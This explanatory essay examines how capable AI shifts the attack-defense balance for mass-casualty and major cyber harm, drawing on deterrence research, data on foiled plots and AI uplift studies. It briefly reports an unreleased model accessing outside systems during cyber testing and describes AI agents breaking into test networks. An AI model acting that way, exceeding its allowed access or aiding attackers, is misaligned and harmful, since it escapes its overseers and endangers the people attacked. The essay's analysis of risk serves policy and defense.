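# How highly capable AI affects the balance between attack and defense for deliberate severe harm

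## What is being judged

The offense-defense balance compares how easy it is to carry out an attack with how easy it is to stop one. The idea comes from the study of war between states, and writers on AI now apply it to attackers of every kind, including individuals. Few people try to cause mass death or major disruption, and most who try fail or get caught. Highly capable AI could change this in either direction, because a system that finds a software flaw can help a company repair it or an intruder exploit it. The question is whether AI will cause more or fewer people to attempt a given kind of severe harm, and more or fewer of them to succeed.

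### Deliberate severe harm

Deliberate severe harm means mass death, mass injury or major disruption that a person, group or state intends to cause. Where to set the threshold for "severe" is a choice, and published thresholds differ widely. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the threshold was thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The monetary threshold in SB 53 is less than a hundredth of OpenAI's 2025 figure. OpenAI adopted a similar, lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, and by August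 it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anyone judging how AI affects severe harm has to pick a threshold first, because AI could make billion-dollar disruption easier without making mass death any easier to cause.

The word "deliberate" excludes accidents. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, sorts cyber attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists (who attack for a political cause), thrill seekers and insiders. Some thrill seekers and insiders do damage by mistake, for instance while probing a system out of curiosity. The damage can be serious, but deterrence works on people who expect to fail or be punished, so it has little effect on someone who never meant to attack.

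It also excludes harm that AI systems do without a human attacker. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts loss of control under malfunctions. One example is an unreleased OpenAI model that accessed outside systems during the company's own cyber testing, which eWeek reported in August 2026. The boundary is less clear when a person launches an autonomous agent and leaves it to work alone. SB 53 has separate clauses for expert-level help with weapons, for cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight, and for a model that escapes its developer's control. The second clause could cover both malfunctions and crimes. In such cases, the harm is deliberate if a person chose it, however much of the work the software did.

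### From armies to computer networks

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, set out the theory in 1978 to explain why states that want only to be left alone still end up in arms races and wars. One state's army, built for protection, frightens the neighbors, who build armies of their own. Jervis argued that this spiral is worst when offense has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. The advantage depends on how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces, and on whether it is better, with the forces both sides already have, to strike first or to wait. States can misjudge which side has the advantage. Before 1914, European leaders looked back on Bismarck's short, decisive wars and expected the next one to favor the attacker too, but it led to years of stalemate in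 the trenches.

In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance in a form that one could try to measure: the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. The definition assumes that both sides use their forces about as well as they can. A higher ratio favors defense. The old rule of thumb that an invader needs three soldiers for every defender is a rough version of the same ratio, counting soldiers instead of money.

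Analysts still compare the costs of attack and defense in computer networks, even though networks have no literal territory to take and many attackers are not states. Huntley and Shives, in *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace*, collect the arguments on whether attack or defense has the advantage. The analyst Martin Libicki, looking at American military spending around 2009, argued that it takes far more than a dollar of defense to offset another dollar of offense. On the other side, the strategist Colin Gray pointed out that attackers need detailed, current intelligence about their targets, and that a defender who can absorb damage and carry on has lost little. People can also rebuild networks to remove whole classes of attack, which they can't do with natural terrain.

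Lohn found nine published arguments that cyber conflict favors offense and nine that it favors defense, and concluded that no single answer covers the whole field. This is partly because "balance" can refer to what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, how much influence a threat provides, or even the daily inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. Spending alone is hard to measure, since estimates of what an offensive operation costs vary by a factor of a million.

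The balance between offense and defense becomes a usable concept once one specifies the aim, the kind of attack and the actors. Rebecca Slayton's 2017 policy brief for International Security, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, makes the case for specifying the aim. Breaking into an information system can be cheap. Making machinery fail in a particular way is expensive, because the attacker must understand the physical plant as well as the computers that run it, and much of that knowledge is in engineers' heads. Slayton's example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. It probably cost the attackers, the United States and Israel, more than it cost Iran, and it set the nuclear program back by less than three months. The prospects of offense and defense within the same technology thus depended on what the attacker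 wanted. The example is old, though, and AI may well reduce the cost of skilled labor, which Slayton found to be the main cost on both sides.

The kind of attack also matters. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack separately and finds no uniform pattern in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) covers only individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic, and leaves state programs to a separate analysis.

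Defenders differ as much as attackers do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, highlights organizations with little money and old computer systems, which cannot adopt AI defenses but still face attackers who use AI. The same model could therefore make a large bank safer and a small hospital less safe.

### Why the shift matters more than the score

Judging how AI changes the balance between offense and defense in cyberspace does not require knowing which is ahead, a question scholars have debated for decades. Huntley and Shives call that question overly simplistic and say policymakers should instead ask how technology is shifting the balance. Lohn takes the same view of AI, arguing that policy should aim to push the balance further toward defense, whichever side is ahead today.

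Judging the shift is also more practical, because it doesn't require knowing how many people would like to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows that number, and estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If AI doubles the share of these people who are able to act, and nothing else changes, the expected number of attacks doubles whether there are five hundred of them or five thousand. The number still matters when deciding how much to spend on prevention, because doubling a tiny risk calls for a different response than doubling a large one.

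### A chain of factors

A short multiplication splits the question into parts that can each be checked against evidence:

*expected successful attacks = people motivated × share able to act × share not stopped beforehand × share of attempts that succeed*

Expected damage is the number of attacks multiplied by the average damage per attack. The two factors are worth separating because AI could make attacks more common without making them worse, and good backups reduce the damage from a cyberattack without preventing it.

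Some invented figures for one year show how the chain works. A thousand people are motivated, and 1% of them, ten people, are able to act. The authorities stop 80% of the ten beforehand, which leaves two. Half of the attempts succeed, so the expected number of successful attacks is one. The table changes only the share of motivated people who are able to act and the share of those who are stopped beforehand.

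| Invented case | Share able | Share stopped | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 80% | 1 |
| AI doubles the share able | 2% | 80% | 2 |
| AI helps attackers hide | 1% | 60% | 2 |
| Both at once | 2% | 60% | 4 |
| More are able, but more are stopped | 2% | 90% | 1 |
| Very effective prevention | 1% | 95% | 0.25 |
| The same, slightly weakened | 1% | 90% | 0.5 |

The number of successful attacks depends on how many people get through. If the share stopped falls from 80% to 60%, the share who get through rises from 20% to 40%, so successes double. A fall from 95% to 90%, or from 99% to 98%, has the same effect. A small decline in prevention therefore increases successful attacks most, proportionally, in societies that prevent attacks well, and it would be hard to notice in a year or two of records. Evidence on foiled plots gives some idea of how high the real share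 stopped is. The fifth row shows the opposite effect, with better policing cancelling the whole increase from a doubling in the number of people able to act.

If attacks are independent, an expected value of one attack per year means about a 63% chance of at least one that year, and an expected value of two means about an 86% chance. For the gravest harms, the expected number is far below one and can be read as a probability, so 0.01 means roughly a 1% chance.

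Multiplying averages can mislead when the factors are connected. Suppose AI doubles the able group from ten people to twenty, but the ten newcomers are careless and the authorities catch 95% of them. The newcomers add 0.25 expected successes, so the total rises to 1.25 rather than the 2 in the table. Multiplying averages can also underestimate the total, if the AI that gives people the skill also teaches them caution. Motivation may also change, since people who think an attack is hopeless may never consider one, and some of them would reconsider if AI made it look feasible. It is safest to do the calculation separately for each group of attackers and add up the results, as Righetti does for people with different levels of scientific training.

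Published models have much the same form. Righetti uses six factors: the number of people in each group, the share with the technical ability, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. Murray and colleagues use four for cyberattack: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success, and the damage per attack. Attempts are a separate factor because a hacker who fails against one target can try another. If each attacker in the invented example made three attempts a year, the result would be three. In Murray and colleagues' models, AI raised the risk through all four factors and none played the key role, so a study of one factor can miss much of the change. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, which is sensible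 because their experts disagreed widely about quantities such as the number of attackers.

A chain of this kind can also leave out AI's help to defenders. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm that AI adds through attackers but assumes that AI gives defenders no help, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The result is a gross figure, whereas judging a shift in the balance requires a net figure, with AI's help to police, network defenders and hospitals included in the same chain. For example, the share of attempts that succeed depends on what both sides invest, a relation that modelers express with a formula called a contest success function.

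### AI in December 2026, and the steps of the judgment

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's newest models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, once in little more than five hours and for about $50 of computing, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that defenders can use the same skills in reading code and searching for flaws. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop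 biological weapons.

To get from such results to a judgment, an analyst first states the harm, the kind of attack and the actors, and finds out how norms, law, policing and intelligence keep attacks rare today. The analyst then measures what AI adds to attackers' abilities, asks whether it makes attackers harder to detect or deter, and measures what it adds to defenders. The last steps are to combine the two sides, allow for who gets the capability first, and check the result against recorded attacks before choosing what to do. Cyberattack is the running example for these steps, and biological attack is the contrast.

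## How norms, law, policing and intelligence prevent severe harm

Norms leave most people with no wish to attack, and the law threatens the rest with punishment. Both mainly reduce the number of people motivated to attack. Legal controls on dangerous materials reduce the share of those people who are able to act. Police and intelligence services find plotters, and laws that allow arrests before an attack raise the share who are stopped beforehand. The share of attempts that succeed depends more on how well the target is protected, for example by guards, backups or vaccines.

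### Norms

Very few people turn political anger into violence. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023), a study from START, the University of Maryland's terrorism research center, cites an estimate that only one in a thousand people who sympathize with a terrorist organization's goal acts on it. Many of the others lack the means or the nerve, so the figure doesn't measure conscience alone. But most people think killing strangers is wrong and would not do it even if they were sure to get away with it. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people who take part in atrocities usually have to overcome this restraint by persuading themselves that the victims are to blame or that a leader is responsible.

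Fear of other people's disapproval adds to moral restraint. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime and punishment, Nagin points out that an arrested offender can lose the respect of friends and family as well as social and economic standing, and that these losses may far exceed the legal penalty. Armed groups face similar pressure because they need money, recruits and shelter from a wider population. The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins argued in the 1970s that terrorists therefore wanted a large audience more than many deaths. That argument applies poorly to groups that don't care what outsiders think, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and to a lone attacker whose only audience is an online circle that applauds killing.

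Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons carry a particular stigma. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that American leaders came to believe a civilized country does not use nuclear weapons, and that this helps explain why they did not use them in Vietnam, against an enemy that had none. Skeptics answer that the leaders also feared a Soviet or Chinese response and saw few useful targets. Public support for the taboo may be weak. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a majority of Americans approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city in an imagined war if it would spare the lives of American soldiers. The taboo on chemical weapons also has a mixed record. The main armies in Europe held large stocks throughout the Second World War but did not use them on the battlefield, partly from fear of retaliation. Iraq used chemical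 weapons in the 1980s, and Syria did in the 2010s.

No comparable revulsion deters attacks on computer networks. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but the rule is voluntary. That December, hackers whom Western governments link to Russian military intelligence cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine. Some criminals recognize limits, or at least claim to. After its attack led to the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline in 2021, the extortion group DarkSide said it wanted only money and did not mean to cause problems for society, though it may have been motivated more by fear of the American government than by shame.

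### The threat of punishment

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that an offender weighs crime like any other risky choice. If *Y* is the gain from the crime, *f* the cost of the punishment in the same units, *p* the chance of receiving it and *U* the offender's utility (how much a given outcome is worth to that person), the expected utility of the crime is

*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

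Someone who cares only about average results would therefore commit the crime if *Y* is greater than *p* × *f*. Suppose the gain is 100, the punishment is a loss of 800 and the chance of punishment is 10%. The expected loss is 80, which is less than the gain, so the person commits the crime. Doubling either the chance of punishment or its severity raises the expected loss to 160, which is enough to deter them. Under this rule, a government has no reason to prefer more detectives to longer sentences unless one is cheaper.

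Nagin concludes from research on offenders that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. One of the five studies of imprisonment that Nagin finds most convincing looked at California's "three strikes" law, under which people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rates were only about 20% lower than those of a similar group with one such conviction. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending barely changed at the age of 18, when penalties rise sharply. By contrast, the threat of a short time in prison worked well on people who owed court fines, when prison was imminent and almost certain if they didn't pay.

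The social consequences of arrest may explain much of this. In the example, suppose that only 200 of the 800 comes from the prison sentence and the other 600 comes from losing friends, reputation and work. Doubling the sentence then raises the expected loss only from 80 to 100, while doubling the chance of arrest still raises it to 160. Ignorance also contributes, because a longer sentence can't deter someone who doesn't know about it. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of Nagin's work, notes that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes.

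This evidence comes from theft, gun crime and unpaid fines, and nobody has a sample of would-be mass killers who faced different sentences. The people closest to Becker's calculating offender are criminals who break into networks for money, and their chance of arrest is low. The think tank Third Way estimated in 2018 that fewer than 1% of reported cyber incidents in the United States led to any action against the attacker, and many attackers live in countries that will not extradite them. Raising the maximum sentence for hacking would do little to deter these criminals, and a real prospect of arrest would probably do more.

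Punishment deters suicidal and ideological attackers poorly. In Becker's model, *f* is close to zero for a person who plans to die in the attack, however harsh the law is, because that person can't go to prison afterward. An ideological attacker may value *Y* enormously, or may see a trial as publicity and a long sentence as proof of sacrifice. The prospect of failure can still deter such people, since few want to die or spend decades in prison for nothing. A well-guarded target or the suspicion that their group is full of informants therefore deters them more than the threat of a life sentence. Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins argued in a 2002 RAND study that the people around the attacker are easier to deter. Financiers, suppliers and recruiters usually expect to survive, and they have property, careers and families to lose.

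### Arrest before an attack, and treaties between states

Even when the threat of punishment fails to deter someone, the police can still step in early, because preparing for an attack is also a crime. Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime. The general US federal conspiracy law also requires some act toward carrying out the agreement, though the act can be minor. A person acting alone can be guilty of attempt, but only after taking a substantial step toward the crime, beyond thinking and talking about it. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 applies earlier, making any conduct in preparation for a terrorist act a crime if the person intends to commit one or help someone else do so. US law also bans possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, and the main US hacking law covers attempts and conspiracies.

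These laws raise the share of plotters who are stopped, at the risk of convicting people who would never have acted. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011), a study of unsuccessful attacks on Americans, describes six men from Lackawanna, New York, who attended an al-Qaeda training camp in 2001. The authorities arrested them in 2002 after an intercepted email mentioned a "very huge" meal, which looked like code. Investigators found no firm evidence that the men were planning an attack, and most of them seem to have turned away from violence after coming home. They pleaded guilty to providing material support to terrorists. In a later plot against the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey, the FBI watched the group for 15 months and made its arrests when two members tried to buy machine guns. Waiting produced much stronger evidence, but it is safe only when investigators can keep watching the plotters.

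No police force has authority over states, so preventing them from causing severe harm depends partly on treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and international inspectors check their nuclear materials. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban whole classes of weapons. Inspectors also check compliance with the chemical ban, but the biological one has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program for years after joining. Treaties also restrain individuals indirectly, because members of the chemical and biological conventions must forbid the same activities within their own borders. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and to control the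 materials used to make them. These laws and controls reduce the share of people who want to cause severe harm and are able to do it.

No treaty bans cyber weapons. The nearest equivalent is the Budapest Convention of 2001, under which members outlaw hacking and help each other's police, but Russia and China have not joined. Governments instead try to make hostile operations harder. In a speech summarized in Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5, said that the expulsion of 1,000 Russian officials from embassies since the invasion of Ukraine has forced Russia to rely on volunteers and hired criminals. Iran also uses criminals, and operations connected to it have led to more than 50 arrests in Britain. Pushing states toward such proxies makes ordinary policing more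 useful, because hired criminals can be imprisoned, while officials with diplomatic immunity can only be sent home.

### How police and intelligence services find plots

The most detailed evidence on who discovers plots comes from the United States. For *Building on Clues*, Strom, Hollywood and colleagues (2011) collected every plot they could find in public sources against US targets outside war zones between 1999 and 2009. They included only plots intended to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. Several researchers checked each case and recorded the clue that first brought the plot to official attention, or could have. The authorities or the public foiled 68 of the 86 plots (79%), and the other 18 went ahead.

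In more than 80% of the foiled plots, the first clue came from law enforcement or the public. Federal agents supplied it in 20 cases, the public in 20, state or local police in 15, and intelligence work in the remaining 13. Most often, somebody reported the plot itself, either a member of the public (12 plots) or an informant or undercover agent whom a plotter had asked for help (12 plots). Another 12 plots emerged from investigations of other matters. Six of these were crimes that supported the plot, such as robbery or counterfeiting, and six were unrelated, such as traffic stops and parole violations. Only one plot surfaced because somebody noticed possible surveillance of a target, although public awareness campaigns have heavily emphasized such behavior.

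Dahl reached a similar conclusion from a larger set, 176 plots against Americans that failed between 1987 and October 2010. Dahl argues that services usually stop an attack because they have precise information about a particular plot by particular people, and that most of it comes from informants, undercover officers and local tips. Of the 89 domestic plots that the authorities thwarted, human sources of this kind helped stop 66, while intercepted calls, emails and other online monitoring helped stop eleven. Dahl rejects the view, held by many officials after the attacks of September 11, 2001, that the government already had the information it needed and analysts had failed to "connect the dots." Strom and colleagues likewise found only three plots in which links to other investigations or intelligence files triggered the full investigation.

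The decisive information can be ordinary, as in the Fort Dix case. In January 2006 the plotters asked an electronics store to copy a video of their training onto a DVD. An employee saw men firing what looked like automatic rifles and told the police, and the FBI then placed two informants in the group. Intercepting communications matters more when a plotter has contacts abroad. British intelligence read emails between a suspect in Britain and an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan. The same contact was writing to Najibullah Zazi, an immigrant in Colorado, and a quite specific tip from Britain helped the FBI stop Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009.

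Clues help prevent attacks only if someone follows them up. Strom and colleagues found that seven of the 18 executed attacks had left clues beforehand that the authorities could have used to stop them. In four cases, including September 11, the authorities dropped the clue or did not pass it on, and in the other three the attacker was already under investigation or supervision or had been questioned. The volume of leads makes some mistakes inevitable. Jensen and colleagues report that the FBI had more than 3,000 open terrorism investigations, many of which would never lead to an attack. If AI increased the number of plausible threats but not the number of investigators, more real plots would probably succeed, even if each one were as easy to notice as before.

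Whether police foil attacks mainly through surveillance or through tips depends on whom they are watching. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017, of which 82% were wholly or partly foiled. Surveillance or informants were the main reason in about two-thirds of the foiled cases, and tips from the community or family in only 17%. American agencies concentrated on jihadists after 2001, and of the 114 plots with enough detail, 61 came to official attention while the plotters were still only communicating their intent. Tips matter more for stopping mass shooters, who often belong to no organization. RAND's *About the Mass Attacks Defense Toolkit* describes a set of 640 public attacks and plots between 1995 and 2020 that endangered, or would have endangered, at least four people. Irving, in an article on the study, reports that more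 than half were thwarted before anyone got hurt, two-thirds of those because of a tip from the public. The public could report more, since people worried about a potential shooter are more likely to confront the person or do nothing than to call the authorities.

Jensen and colleagues built the newest large American dataset, which covers 1990 to 2021 and separates plots by their aim. Their figures show how much the share of plots foiled depends on the kind of plot.

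| Study | Plots covered | Share foiled |
|---|---|---|
| Strom and colleagues | 86 against US targets, 1999–2009 | 79% |
| START | 121 by jihadists in the US, 1993–2017 | 82%, including partly foiled |
| RAND | 640 public mass attacks and plots in the US, 1995–2020 | More than half |
| Jensen and colleagues | US extremist plots to kill or injure four or more people, 1990–2021 | 64% |
| Jensen and colleagues | US extremist property crimes, 1990–2021 | 14% |

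The data on plots to kill or injure at least four people fit into the chain of factors. Out of every 100 plots, law enforcement foiled about 64 in the planning stage. In eight more, the attackers tried and failed, for instance because a bomb did not go off. The attackers used their weapons in the other 28, but only nine of these attacks caused four or more casualties. So about 36% of the plots were not stopped beforehand and about a quarter of those achieved their aim, and both factors help keep such attacks rare.

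The share of all plots in the data that achieved their aims fell from about 48% in the 1990s to about 25% in each of the next two decades. Better policing is one likely reason. Before September 11, the FBI had 35 joint terrorism task forces, which bring federal and local officers together, and it now has more than 200. But the mix of plots also shifted from property crimes, which usually succeed, to mass-casualty plots, which usually fail, so the figures don't measure how much policing improved.

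European evidence is more recent but less complete. The BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* reports that MI5 and the police disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots in Britain between the start of 2020 and October 2025, and intervened in hundreds of developing threats. Without a matching count of the attacks that went ahead, we can't calculate the share of plots that were disrupted. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 official reports from security services in 23 European Union countries and found that the terrorist threat was persistent but not fundamentally transformed. Most of those reports date from 2025, so they provide little evidence about the AI systems of late 2026.

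### Limits of the evidence

All the studies of plots rely on public sources, which miss attacks that intelligence services stopped in secret and plots that quietly collapsed. Counting the attacks stopped in secret would raise both the share of plots foiled and the share of those credited to intelligence. Strom and colleagues acknowledge this gap and warn against treating their counts as statistics. Dahl's data also contain only failed plots. If informants were just as common in successful plots, finding them in many failed ones would be little evidence that they help stop attacks. Jensen and colleagues compared both kinds and found that an informant and a bystander's tip were each associated with a more than 90% lower likelihood of success. That supports Dahl's view, although police may also find it easier to place informants among clumsy plotters.

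The choice of which cases to count matters even more. Strom and colleagues left out small attacks on property, including more than 135 by animal rights and environmental groups, because they could find little information about them. Police had foiled none of these attacks. Adding 135 such cases would reduce the share foiled from 79% to about 31%. This is a reason for caution in applying the higher figure to cyberattack, because a network intrusion, like an arson attack on an empty building, threatens no one in advance and often takes place before anyone knows there is something to report.

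Informants also make the numbers harder to interpret. In some cases an undercover officer supplied a fake bomb and waited for the suspect to press the button. Critics argue that the government created some of these plots and that it has used the method unfairly against minorities. Jensen and colleagues find some support for the charge of unfairness, since 42% of the 316 plots foiled through informants or undercover agents involved jihadists, and less than a quarter involved anti-government or white supremacist extremists. The effect on the overall share of plots foiled may be small. If none of the twelve plots that Strom and colleagues traced to a request to an informant or undercover agent would otherwise have gone ahead, the share falls from 79% to 76%. Other cases in which informants became involved later could lower it further.

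Deterrence is mostly invisible in these records. Dahl found nine plots that the plotters called off, including one by Saajid Badat, who was supposed to blow up an airliner at the same time as the "shoe bomber" Richard Reid but backed out. People who drop the idea of an attack for fear of prison, or never consider one because it repels them, leave no record. The studies can therefore show how often the authorities stop a plot, but not how many plots the fear of being stopped prevents. If AI made people more confident of escaping, the first sign might be a rise in attempts, with the share foiled unchanged.

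The data are also a poor match for the harms at issue. Most of the plots involved guns or bombs, and a "mass casualty" plot in Jensen and colleagues' data is one with at least four intended victims, compared with more than 50 in California's SB 53. Their records contain no cyberattacks among the warning signs for any ideology. Only seven of the 86 plots in *Building on Clues* involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The taboo may explain part of that small number, but these weapons are also hard to make, and plot counts can't be used to separate the two reasons. This matters because AI could make a weapon easier to build without making people more willing to use it.

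### What prevention depends on

Prevention works partly because an attacker usually needs other people, who may reveal the plot. Recruiting is especially risky, and twelve plotters exposed themselves by approaching an informant or undercover agent. In *Building on Clues*, nearly 30% of plots by lone individuals went ahead, compared with 16% of those by groups. START found that true "lone wolves," who had no outside guidance or face-to-face contact with fellow plotters, were behind only 14% of jihadist plots, but 63% of those classified as actual or possible lone wolves had some success. Accomplices can also help a plot succeed. Jensen and colleagues found that plotters with denser social networks were more likely to succeed, while those who tried to recruit were less likely to. Plotters with trusted friends already have help and don't need to approach strangers.

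An AI system that could do an accomplice's work would remove one person who might inform on the plot. It might also rule out a conspiracy charge, which requires an agreement between people. Prosecutors would then have to rely on laws against attempt, preparation or possession, some of which apply only at a later stage. Counter Terror Business' *MI5 director general gives annual threat update* reports that MI5's teams have already shifted to mostly investigating individuals and small groups instead of large, established networks.

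Acquaintances can expose a plot even when they have no part in it. Among the foiled mass-casualty plots in Jensen and colleagues' data, 33% came to light through a tip from the community and almost 10% through family or friends. Many attackers make threats, boast or look for approval, and someone overhears. If a would-be attacker confided in a chatbot instead, relatives and friends would be less likely to notice, though the company running the chatbot might.

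Suppliers give early warning less often than one might expect. In *Building on Clues*, a report of stockpiled weapons or materials was never the first clue to a plot, but such stocks were among the most common evidence found once an investigation began. Controls on materials may therefore prevent more attacks by making weapons hard to get than by exposing buyers. Plots that relied on hard-to-get weapons were much less likely to succeed, and American extremists have moved from explosives toward guns, which many already own. AI has fewer suppliers to replace in a cyberattack, because a hacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, while a biological attacker still needs physical materials and somewhere to work with them.

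Long preparation gives all these people more time to notice something. Suppose a plot has a 10% chance of being discovered in any given month. The chance that it stays hidden for a year is 0.9^12, or about 28%. If AI cut the preparation to three months, that chance would rise to about 73%, and about 2.6 times as many plots would get through, even with equally good policing. These figures are invented, and a hurried plotter may be careless and easier to spot. But the example shows why the speed of preparation deserves as much attention as its difficulty.

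Lack of skill keeps some motivated people from attempting severe harm and causes many attempts to fail. It also forces plotters to find experts, train or practice, which takes time and involves people who might report them, so they are more likely to be caught before they act. AI that makes up for missing skill could therefore raise the share of motivated people able to act, the share not stopped beforehand and the share of attempts that succeed. A biological attack would still require laboratory work and materials, so several of the older barriers would remain. Cyberattacks face fewer of these barriers. Hackers can work alone from a country that will not arrest them, and much of what prevents a severe attack is the time and skill needed to get through the target's defenses.

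## Measuring what AI adds to attackers

AI can supply some of the skill a cyberattack requires and reduce the time it takes, but how much it adds depends on the attacker. A program that writes working attack code gives a beginner a new ability, but it may save an intelligence service only a few days' work.

### How AI enlarges capability

Beginners gain most when AI does skilled work for them. Thrill seekers, hacktivists and lone terrorists may have a motive but no training, so AI raises the share of them who can act. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes how quickly this has happened in capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which players break into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text. People who had eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025 found the harder challenges very difficult, even if they had a technical background.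 Users with no cyber expertise can now solve all of them with an AI agent, a program that carries out a long task by itself. These exercises always have a solution and usually nobody defends the target, so the results show a gain in skill but do not show how many real attacks would succeed.

Professional criminals and state hackers can already do the skilled work, and AI lets them do more of it. *Offense at Scale*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, uses "attacker scarcity" for the old assumption that sophisticated attacks need rare experts and a lot of time, which limits the number of targets. Experts who hand part of the job to AI can attack more targets or spend longer on the hard ones, so both the number of attempts and the share that succeed may rise. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judges that AI is unlikely to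 change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, efficiency and scale. States with few trained hackers probably gain more than the major cyber powers, which can already assign a large team to an important target.

AI can also replace a team of specialists. A serious intrusion often takes several, and recruiting them is risky for a lone attacker or small group. Using AI instead avoids that risk, so these attackers gain more than an organization that already has a full staff.

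Lower costs matter most to criminals who attack for money. Sophisticated attacks used to take so much expert labor that criminals either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used crude automated tools against thousands. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents remove this constraint because they can try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so criminals can profit even if most attempts fail. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has also observed AI reducing attackers' costs, although the attackers exploit familiar weaknesses.

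Cost can matter more than skill in determining which targets are worth attacking. Leaving aside the risk of punishment, an attack is profitable on average if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost. In a hypothetical example, a human team that charges $50,000 per attempt and succeeds half the time needs targets worth more than $100,000. An AI agent that costs $200 per attempt and succeeds only 2% of the time needs targets worth more than $10,000, so it makes much smaller organizations worth attacking despite being far less skilled.

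More crime of this sort doesn't necessarily mean more severe harm. Ten thousand separate thefts of $100,000 total a billion dollars, but none of them comes near the billion-dollar threshold for a single incident in California's SB 53. Zhuo and colleagues worry more about neglected parts of infrastructure systems, which attackers used to ignore but could use to reach something important.

### Capability and uplift

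A capability test measures what a model can do by itself. Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with the model and what the same person can do with other available tools. A model that can break into a company network provides little uplift to a state service that could have broken in anyway. But a model that can't complete an attack alone may still provide substantial uplift to someone who is stuck on one step and needs an explanation.

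People may also fail to make full use of a model's abilities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI models working alone often scored higher on biology questions than beginners who used them. The beginners sometimes made the answers worse, so the models' own scores would have been a poor estimate of how well the beginners could do with their help.

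Agents narrow the gap between capability and uplift. If a model can do all the work once it is given a goal, a beginner can achieve roughly what the model can. A capability test is therefore better evidence of uplift in cyberattack than in biological attack, where a person has to do much of the work by hand. Even in cyberattack, the user must still get access to the model, get past its safeguards and have some use for a successful break-in.

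Companies define some danger thresholds by capability and others by uplift. OpenAI uses capability for its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. A model reaches it if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a high-level goal. Developers often define their thresholds for biological risk by uplift, such as meaningful help to a novice. A reader who sees that a model has crossed a threshold should check which of the two the company measured.

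### Reading an uplift trial

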